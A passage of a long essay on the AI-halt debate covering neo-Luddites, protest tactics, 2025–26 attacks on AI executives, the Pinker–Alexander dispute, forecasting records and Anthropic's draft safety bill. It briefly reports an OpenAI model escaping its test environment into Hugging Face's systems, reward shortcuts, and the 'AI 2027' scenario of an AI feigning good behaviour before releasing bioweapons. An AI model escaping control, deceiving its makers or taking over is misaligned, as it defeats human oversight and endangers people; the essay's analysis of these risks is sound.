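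The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian state and drive the work underground. He accepted narrower prohibitions, such as one on nanomachines that could reproduce in the wild. A ban on superintelligence has a narrow aim, but in practice it would also restrict other AI, because developers would use much the same chips and methods for a superintelligence as for a medical assistant. Supporters can fairly say that they favour most technology, but they still have to count delays in medicine among the ban's drawbacks.

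### Luddites by choice

Zachary Loeb, a writer on technology, turned the charge of alarmism back on ITIF. He opened *Warding Off General Ludd* with a mock warning that the Luddites were the greatest danger to humanity. He recalled that the original Luddites opposed machinery "hurtful to commonality", meaning harmful to the common good. Perelman (2016), in *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, also objected to ITIF's Luddite Awards, arguing that not all innovation is good.

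A neo-Luddite movement had existed since about 1990, when the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published a manifesto for it. Glendinning said neo-Luddites were not against technology, but she called for dismantling nuclear, genetic, television and computer technologies. Brian Merchant's demands are more modest. In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), he presents the Luddites as a labour movement fighting factory owners who used machines to push down wages, and compares those owners to the heads of Uber and Amazon. He concludes that workers should have a say in how employers use machines.

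Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) raises the same concern about AI and opposes letting companies, alone or with governments, decide how society uses it. Other groups have taken the name for more personal reasons. Teenagers in Brooklyn who had swapped their smartphones for basic phones founded the Luddite Club, which meets to read and draw.

These Luddites and the halt advocates would disagree about many actual machines. Merchant objects to the software that sets warehouse workers' pace, but his complaint would mostly disappear if the workers owned it. Yudkowsky doesn't object to that software, but a superintelligence owned by a workers' cooperative would frighten him as much as one owned by Google. Merchant has also dismissed much of the industry's apocalyptic talk as marketing.

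Halt advocates and modern Luddites do share a concern about power. Da Rui said people were resisting AI as "an extremely centralised form of power", an objection a modern Luddite could also make. A coalition can form around that concern, but it makes the Luddite label harder for halt advocates to escape. In a forum discussion, *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, one critic complained that many in the group were trying to unite all opponents of AI, including neo-Luddites.

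### Do halt advocates hurt the moderates?

The same critic thought PauseAI was copying the climate movement without the scientific consensus that backs climate activists. Blockading an AI company's office while talking about extinction, the critic wrote, "will just make you look like a doomsayer caricature". If so, some of the ridicule may fall on researchers who only want more safety work. Others hope instead that a demand to stop everything will make a demand for safety tests look mild.

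Sociologists call this influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates the radical flank effect, and it can help or hurt the moderates. Herbert Haines found that moderate American civil rights organisations received much more money from outside donors in the 1960s as Black militancy grew. The timing is consistent with militants having helped the moderates, though the growing prominence of the whole movement could also explain the increase.

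In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported two experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants. When a radical faction used tactics such as property destruction, participants supported the moderate faction more, because it seemed less radical by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. This is a problem for the theory that calls for a halt increase support for more moderate AI proposals, since halt advocates are radical mainly in their demands. PauseAI, for example, marches and lobbies but explicitly rejects law-breaking.

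Field evidence on tactics is consistent with this. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became somewhat more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But in experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that blocking traffic or damaging property reduced support for the movement responsible. PauseAI's claim that there is no evidence of a backlash against non-violent protest is therefore too strong.

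All of this assumes that the public can tell the factions apart, which is doubtful for AI. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, had to explain the difference between two groups with nearly the same name. Stop AI's founders had belonged to PauseAI until Holly Elmore, who runs its American sister organisation, threw them out for wanting to break the law. Hinton and Bengio both signed the October 2025 Statement, so some of the best-known researchers are also halt advocates. No study has yet measured whether calls for a halt help or harm the case for milder rules on AI.

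### Threats and attacks, 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting a colleague during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. Stop AI says it removed him from the group. It also warned AI companies and the public, according to statements collected in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

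On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Federal prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, and alleged that he had travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company (U.S. Department of Justice, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction", according to the criminal complaint (Fortune, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer said in July that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

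Within days of the attack, critics blamed extinction rhetoric. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, according to *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the doomers' ideas "do have consequences". According to The AI Daily Brief's summary of his view, Andreessen held that people who preach an apocalypse are morally and legally responsible for what their followers do. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence.

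The organisations condemned the attack. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years, that moderators had warned him about one of them, and that he had never held a role in the group. One message read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI also said that without peaceful movements, frightened people would be left to act alone. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

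In *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, Jordan Schachtel granted that the leaders had condemned the violence, but argued that if extinction is likely and institutions fail, a consistent utilitarian will eventually find stronger measures justified. Yudkowsky replies that attacks cannot achieve the goal, because companies would replace a murdered executive and researchers would move to another firm. He compares such attacks to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however certain the parent was of the diagnosis.

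He adds that non-violent movements succeed more often than violent ones. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found that 53 per cent of major non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, against 26 per cent of violent ones. Those campaigns sought to topple governments or win territory, so their success rates are weak evidence about stopping an industry. A commenter on his essay cited a meta-analysis of experiments in which news of non-violent protest raised support for a cause by a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest had no clear effect.

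Arguing that violence would fail also may not persuade people who think it would succeed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares much of Yudkowsky's worry, avoided this problem in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* by calling violence immoral even if it were effective.

The document suggests that fear of extinction shaped Moreno-Gama's choice of target, if the prosecutors' account is right. It is harder to say from so few cases whether such fear makes attacks more frequent. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) reports that four days before the attack on Altman's home, a gunman fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis councilman's house and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". The note did not mention extinction. A true warning can frighten an unstable person, so the attack on Altman's home is not evidence for or against the risk itself.

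Anti-tech violence may be a reason to choose words carefully, and Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, thinks much of that duty falls on the industry. Her article *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026) notes that AI executives have often led the apocalyptic talk. Altman responded to the attack by appealing to people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* pointed out that he had used such rhetoric himself since 2015, when he wrote that if humans are no longer the fittest species, "we may go away".

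## Whose predictions have failed

Steven Pinker has called warnings of AI doom false alarms since 2018. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the failed forecasts are Pinker's own. On 20 September 2026 he challenged Pinker on X to a public debate "anywhere, anytime". They argued in print instead over the next nine weeks.

### The challenge and the replies

Six days later, Pinker declined the debate in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), published in the magazine Quillette. He called such events "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", saying they reduce a complicated question to two sides and reward clever put-downs. He suggested betting on predictions people can check, not on who wins over an audience. Alexander had accused him of spreading personal attacks, such as claiming that people fear AI because they are male or live unconventionally.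 Pinker apologised for any offence and said he had never called Alexander names. But he still called most doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the AI that makes paperclips out of human bodies.

Alexander (2026) answered on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, but he had wanted one anyway because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He then addressed Pinker's arguments in order. Pinker's second reply, on 23 November, was far longer and opened with the ending of "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander had co-written in which an AI exterminates humanity.

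Alexander and Pinker agree on more than their tone suggests. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical summary of their two long pieces, both consider AI dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose banning it, though Alexander sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if safety research falls short. They disagree about what intelligence is and whether more of it would endanger people.

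### Is intelligence one thing that can keep growing?

Pinker objects that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity, running from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he had instead defined it as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment (Aaronson, 2022, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*). By this definition, whether a basketball strategy is intelligent depends on whether the team wants to win or lose, and on whether it plays under professional or college rules. He argued that there are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expected "just better and better gadgets" rather than a superintelligence.

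Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence, but thought he could describe an example. His example was a computer that simulates Einstein's brain and runs it a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, he argued, it would discover special relativity in a few hours. If sped-up simulations of John von Neumann and Jane Austen were added, and they could work with thousands of copies of themselves, human thinkers would soon have little left to do except understand the results.

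Pinker replied that speed helps less than it seems to, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra element in a theory doubles the number of candidates, a machine that checks them a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more elements, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. He also argued that science has to wait for particle accelerators and clinical trials, however fast the scientists think. Aaronson answered the first point by saying that the simulated Einstein would have Einstein's talent for skipping bad theories as well as the extra speed. This is right, but it doesn't answer the point about experiments. AI's most spectacular results so far don't test that point either, because they are in mathematics, which needs no laboratory.

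Alexander's argument requires much less than a sped-up Einstein. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually but sees no good reason to think it will do so just short of human ability. He also argues that intelligence behaves like a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats and primates. Similarly, the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

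Pinker had compared *g* to horsepower in 2022, saying that horsepower is a meaningful number but doesn't explain how a car moves. The comparison is good, but it helps Alexander as much as Pinker, because engineers can raise a car's horsepower for decades without settling what horsepower really is. But the pattern across AI models may have an ordinary explanation, because each generation had more data, more computing power and better engineers than the last, and would have improved at most things for that reason alone. The pattern doesn't show that every ability will keep rising. Alexander's forecast requires only that enough of them do, not that a machine reach what Pinker calls "perfect omniscience".

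### Why a capable machine would or wouldn't hurt people

In 2022, Pinker doubted that AI would want to dominate people. He argued that goals are neither intelligent nor stupid and have to come from outside the system, so a machine could outthink everyone and still be harmless. He thought theorists wasted their talent on machines told only to "cure cancer." He took seriously the dangers of unemployment, unfair sorting of people and deception, and expected each to need its own mix of policies and fixes, as falls, fires and drownings do.

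Alexander argues, in Robbins's summary, that a system can end up with goals its builders never intended, because it generalises wrongly from its training or finds a shortcut to its reward. The OpenAI model that got out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems is a small example of a machine going where its makers did not want it to go. However, they had switched off its safeguards, and what it did falls far short of killing anybody.

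Pinker and Alexander also disagree about whether such a machine could turn on people and keep running. Pinker thinks people are protected because it would need them to make its chips and electricity. Alexander thinks people will hand over control of those supplies. "AI 2027" illustrates his view with an AI that behaves so well that its makers think they have solved the problem of controlling it. Diseases become curable and poverty ends. The AI then spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it releases biological weapons. The machine's dependence on people protects them today, but only as long as people run the factories, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate them.

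### The sceptics' forecasts

Alexander's most damaging charge is that at every stage Pinker thought it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. He cites Pinker's views from 2019, 2022 and 2023.

OpenAI's GPT-2, which predicted the next word in a text, was in the news in 2019. For his New Yorker article *The Next Word*, Seabrook (2019) sent Pinker a sample of its prose. Pinker called it "superficially plausible gobbledygook" and explained that the program lost track of how it had begun a sentence and had no meaning it was trying to express. This was a fair criticism of GPT-2, which had just described a tiny cow and a puddle of red gravy in Ernest Hemingway's front yard. But it was a poor guide to later models, which learned to keep track of long arguments.

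Pinker's 2022 remark is a proper forecast. Gary Marcus had shown that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at very simple sums, such as counting the trophies on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that bigger models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it," because he thought the models lacked a picture of the world and that even astronomical amounts of text could at best compensate for that lack. He was wrong. GPT-4 could do such sums, and in September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

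In Pinker's defence, he wrote at the time that even a model free of blunders would not show that people think the way GPT does, or that general intelligence was close. Besides enlarging their models, developers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and gave models longer to work on each problem. So his forecast was wrong about what AI would be able to do, but less clearly wrong about what size alone would achieve.

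The 2023 remark comes from a Harvard Gazette interview, *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* For 25 years Pinker had opened his psychology course by showing that AI lacked common sense, and he had feared that ChatGPT would ruin the lecture. He asked it whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon. It replied that the question did not specify this. Asked about the future, Pinker said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially, but it will improve." Alexander quotes only the part before the comma, which makes Pinker sound as though he expected AI to stop improving.

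The whole sentence is still a forecast about pace, and it was wrong on the best-known measure of pace. The research group METR estimates the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long skilled people need to do them. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. "Exponential" growth means growth with a steady doubling time. The earlier rate multiplies the length by 3.3 each year, and the later one by roughly 8 to 16.

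Pinker also told the Gazette that we "probably always will have" devices that beat humans at some challenges and lose to them at others. That prediction has held up better and is still true in late 2026, though people now win at far fewer challenges.

Many other forecasters were also too cautious. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AI could plausibly match humans across the board by 2030, reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and their error was small. The first row below comes from Williams and the rest from Todd.

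| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance that AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Todd | 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
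| Todd, August 2025 | 97% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |

Todd has a stake in the result, since it supports his earlier argument, but he reports his own worst misses. He also notes that most forecasters, including him, were cautious about employment and economic growth, and correctly expected no large effect on either by now. Marcus did worse, calling the breakthrough in mathematics "pure fantasy" when Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted it in July 2025.

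### The warners' forecasts

The best-known false alarm in AI is OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to hold back the full version of GPT-2. Dario Amodei, then the company's research director, told Seabrook that until then a piece of writing had been like a certificate that a human was involved. The company feared fake reviews and propaganda, not extinction. According to *GPT-2 sure demos impressively [be skeptical]* (2019), the linguist Mark Liberman thought its reason was weak because fakes from such a model would routinely contain obvious mistakes about the world. In a small test, Seabrook had GPT-2 continue a passage by Pinker and asked people to find where Pinker stopped. Almost all of them, including Amodei, failed.

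OpenAI released smaller versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The alarm was premature for GPT-2, though later models did produce the cheap, convincing fake text that Amodei had in mind. Nobody claimed that GPT-2 might end the world, so the episode is a better example of a company misjudging one product than of a failed prediction of extinction.

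The next candidate for a failed prediction is the open letter of March 2023, in which more than a thousand people asked for a six-month moratorium on training larger AI models. Aaronson's *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be* lists Musk, Russell, Tegmark and Bengio among the signatories, along with Marcus and Ernest Davis, who had spent the previous year exposing GPT-3's stupid mistakes. So even some people who thought little of the technology wanted it to slow down. The pause never happened, and companies went far beyond GPT-4 without a catastrophe following.

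The letter did not give a date for a catastrophe, so the fact that none has happened does not refute it. That fact does count against anyone who signed because they believed the next generation of models was likely to be disastrous. Someone who signed because safety research needed time can say that it still does. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite shutdown, but his prediction is about what happens after somebody builds a superintelligence, so it has not been tested yet.

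"AI 2027" is much easier to check because it dates its predictions. Barnett and colleagues complain that stories of doom make no testable predictions, but this one makes dozens. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, observes that 2027 was about six weeks away and that the scenario's authors had called it their modal, or single most likely, year. He adds that their medians were somewhat later. However, 2027 was their most likely year for the arrival of AGI, and in the passage Pinker quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030.

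"AI 2027" has done well on the parts that people can already check. Todd writes that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace, though that estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario and was assessing its own work. There is also independent evidence. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning about $65 billion. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, also wrote a scenario in 2021 about the years up to 2026, which Williams judges has held up surprisingly well.

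If events kept moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed, what it predicts for mid-2030 would happen between early 2031 and the autumn of 2032. But being right about revenue and software would not make the scenario right about extermination. Its authors have a good record of predicting that AI would become very capable very quickly, but so far they have no record on whether it would lead to extermination.

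Some of the evidence on how AI behaves has gone against the people warning about it. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress in keeping AI under control, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, whose title is Transformer's own opinion. The essay *How hard a problem is alignment?* explains that its writer became less worried over about five years, mainly because some older concerns turned out not to apply to language models. Sceptics should welcome the fact that both lowered their estimates of the danger when AI behaved better than they expected, though neither thinks the danger has gone.

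### What the absence of a catastrophe is worth

Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker, who calls such numbers "moods with decimal points". But someone whose estimate starts as a mood can still work out how much it should change after the years so far without such a catastrophe.

Suppose a person thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, they expect a catastrophe in 200. If they expected only 5 per cent of those catastrophes to have happened by now, they can rule out 10 of the 200, because none has happened. That leaves 190 futures with a catastrophe out of 990, so their estimate falls to about 19 per cent.

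Now suppose they had expected the catastrophe early, with an 80 per cent chance that it would have happened by now. They have to cross out 160 bad futures, which leaves 40 among 840, so their belief should fall from 20 per cent to just under 5. In general, if *p* is the starting belief and *e* is the chance that a catastrophe, if one is coming, would have come by now, the new belief is *p*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *pe*).

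| Chance of a catastrophe by now, if one is coming | Belief before | Belief now |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 19.2% |
| 50% | 20% | 11.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 20% | 1.2% |

How much the people warning of extinction should revise their views depends on what they expected by 2026. Alexander co-wrote a scenario in which AI kills humanity in 2030, so he has almost no reason to revise his view yet. If 2040 arrives without a disaster, he should revise it much more. Anyone who was confident in 2023 that the next few models would kill everybody should have changed their mind already.

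By the same arithmetic, people who gave a low chance to something that then happened should lose a lot of credibility. Suppose that in 2022 a reader thought the superforecasters' estimate of a 2.3 per cent chance of an Olympiad gold and a rival estimate of 50 per cent were equally likely to be right. After AI reached gold in July 2025, the reader should have put about 96 per cent on the rival estimate. AI has produced many surprises about what it can do, but the years so far have been a weak test of whether it would kill everyone. This is why the sceptics' record on capabilities has suffered so much more than the warners' record on catastrophe.

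Only people who have survived can do this calculation. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that a lack of past existential disasters is no sign of safety. If he is right, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. The philosopher John Leslie gave the counterexample of a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and finds that every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. If Leslie is right, the small drop to 19 per cent stands. The problem is also smaller for catastrophes that leave witnesses, such as a permanent loss of human control or an AI disaster that kills millions, and none of those has happened either.

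### Which earlier warnings to compare with

Both sides appeal to history, and each can choose which earlier predictions to count. An AI warning belongs to several groups of predictions at once, and the chance you give it of being true depends on which group you use. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Hardly any scares about new technology, such as those about radio and coffee, came true. Scientists' warnings about a specific physical process, such as those about asbestos and the ozone layer, came true far more often. Among claims about what AI will soon be able to do, bold predictions have mostly been more accurate than cautious ones since 2022.

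Williams, a philosopher who leans towards the sceptics, thinks it is reasonable to start from the rule that crazy things rarely happen. He thinks this rule justifies doubt that a superintelligence will transform the world within a few years. But he admits that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. At most, he writes, they show that the warners are wrong about speed and scale, not about where AI is heading.

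Aaronson made a similar point in 2022 using the pandemic. In February 2020, a sensible person could see that the curve of infections led to an absurd conclusion and start looking for the mistake. By March, the absurd conclusion had turned out to be right. He thought the February skepticism was often the better attitude, at least for outsiders, and gave the Y2K bug as an example. But he warned that only a month separated that skepticism from accepting the absurd conclusion.

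No forecaster has a track record on questions like human extinction. The superforecasters earned their reputation on elections and wars and then misjudged AI. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Extinction is far from an ordinary question, and he says researchers still need to find out how quickly the systems' skill fades as questions become less ordinary.

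### The Y2K bug

The Y2K bug is the most disputed comparison, because it caused little disruption and people disagree about why. Pinker counts it as a false alarm, while Torres credits the repairs. The best evidence for Pinker's view is that countries that spent little on repairs had few problems. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because software companies corrected their products for customers everywhere, so a country that did nothing still got many of the repairs. Some of the least prepared countries also relied less on computers.

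Some Y2K faults did slip through. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages after the date changed, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. The error shows that the bug could hurt people when nobody caught it, but not that planes would have fallen out of the sky. Probably the repairs prevented a great many failures of this size, and the apocalyptic predictions were never likely to come true.

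Anyone who claims that a warning prevented harm therefore has to show what the harm would have been. Chemists could measure the damage to the ozone layer before governments acted and watch it slow down afterwards. Even the programmers of the 1990s could set a computer's clock forward to 1 January 2000 and see what broke. Developers test today's AI models for dangerous behaviour, but they can't test a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

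## Who gains from the warnings and who gains from dismissing them

Without such tests, most people have to decide how far to trust whoever is talking about superintelligence. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately suggested that some AI safety groups served their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). The groups took this as an attempt to intimidate them. Sacks and Kwon also have interests, as do the investors and chip makers who call the danger exaggerated.

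### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that two groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought the trade immoral, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked having one day a week without legal competition. The Baptists made the case in public, and politicians could vote for the laws without mentioning the bootleggers. Yandle thought regulations last longest when they have both kinds of supporter.

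Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his 2023 essay comparing worry about AI to earlier panics. His Baptists sincerely fear AI. His bootleggers are company heads who would profit if the government approved a few AI suppliers and kept out start-ups. He expects the bootleggers to win, as he thinks the big banks did after 2008, when reforms meant to restrain them left them larger. He also suspects the motives of many Baptists, because universities, charities and companies now employ safety experts who are "paid to be doomers".

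Andrew Ng made a similar accusation in October 2023, telling the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Geoffrey Hinton replied that his own case did not fit Ng's theory, because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat.

Yandle's theory explains why a rule passes, but it can't settle whether the Baptists are right. Alcohol harms people regardless of who profits from a ban. The theory also applies to opponents of regulation. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that safety rules could burden, so he could sincerely believe in AI's benefits and still be a bootlegger for the people who want it unregulated.

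Sacks has explained most clearly how rules could shut out rivals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he responded to Dario Amodei's latest proposals by calling the costs of complying "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If, for illustration, audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, they would take about 0.015 per cent of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in September 2026, but half the income of a start-up earning $20 million a year.

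Who gains from a safety law depends largely on which companies it covers. An Anthropic draft bill counts a model as "frontier" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Sacks thinks this would eventually catch much smaller firms, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so a training run of 10²⁵ takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs around $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

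Sacks is therefore right that the threshold is low. But legislators can raise it or add a second test, as California did in its 2025 law by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Safety advocates have a reason to resist a very high threshold, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards. People can disagree about where to set the threshold without assuming that anyone invented the danger.

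### Anthropic's draft bill

If a company were playing up danger to burden its rivals, we would expect it to ask for strict rules. But when Politico published a confidential bill on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, safety advocates attacked the bill as weak.

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the department would have to persuade a federal court. Outside evaluators would check the models, and AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did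 not depend on the result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. A judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent the Commerce Department from ever setting its own standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

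To Hashim, this looks like business interests winning out over safety, although he praises the sections on company security and on AI that carries out AI research. He thinks Anthropic was trying to protect itself from a government that had already targeted it. A spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that Anthropic had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, said that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted and that he would revise the wording on state laws. Zvi Mowshowitz was not reassured, and argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company shows what it will settle for when it circulates a bill.

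The draft is good evidence that self-interest shapes what Anthropic asks for. But the company used its influence to make itself harder to restrain, and tobacco and oil companies do the same without warning of extinction. Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right about the bill, since a law can be too weak to stop a dangerous model and still cost a start-up more than it can afford.

### What Amodei asked for in November

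Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed much stricter rules. In an essay published on 30 November, he asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. Under his proposal, the government could also block training or release. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he wrote that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

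Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September he had told the companies to slow down on their own and stop asking for something in return, and had said that liability for faulty products should keep them in line. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the race is too fast while competing in it. Amodei gives the usual answer that less careful competitors would pull ahead, and adds that liability is necessary but not sufficient. He has a point about extinction, at least, because no one would survive to bring a claim.

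Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, makes a more persuasive case against Amodei than Sacks does. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but argues that the September proposals all benefited Anthropic because they would require rivals to adopt tests and audits the company already used. He adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic went public in November.

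Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. He has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work to apply for those jobs eventually. Paying evaluators equally would require funders who can afford it, probably the same ones who have invested in Anthropic. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, which failed as auditor of the energy company Enron. He thinks bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Amodei's November plan would write evaluators into law, which meets part of this objection, but it does not settle who pays them.

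Karpf also predicted that Amodei would revise his proposals whenever they got in Anthropic's way. So far he has revised them in the other direction, at least on paper. But an essay is easy to write, and what Anthropic's lobbyists support when Congress writes a bill will be better evidence. There is already some evidence about the company's conduct. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and VandeHei and Allen report that it recently delayed training its next model by six weeks. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that it doesn't always.

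### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his first essay on slowing down, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all supported him. The whole sequence took nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Six days later, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. Such an agreement would leave customers paying for products that improve less than they would under competition.

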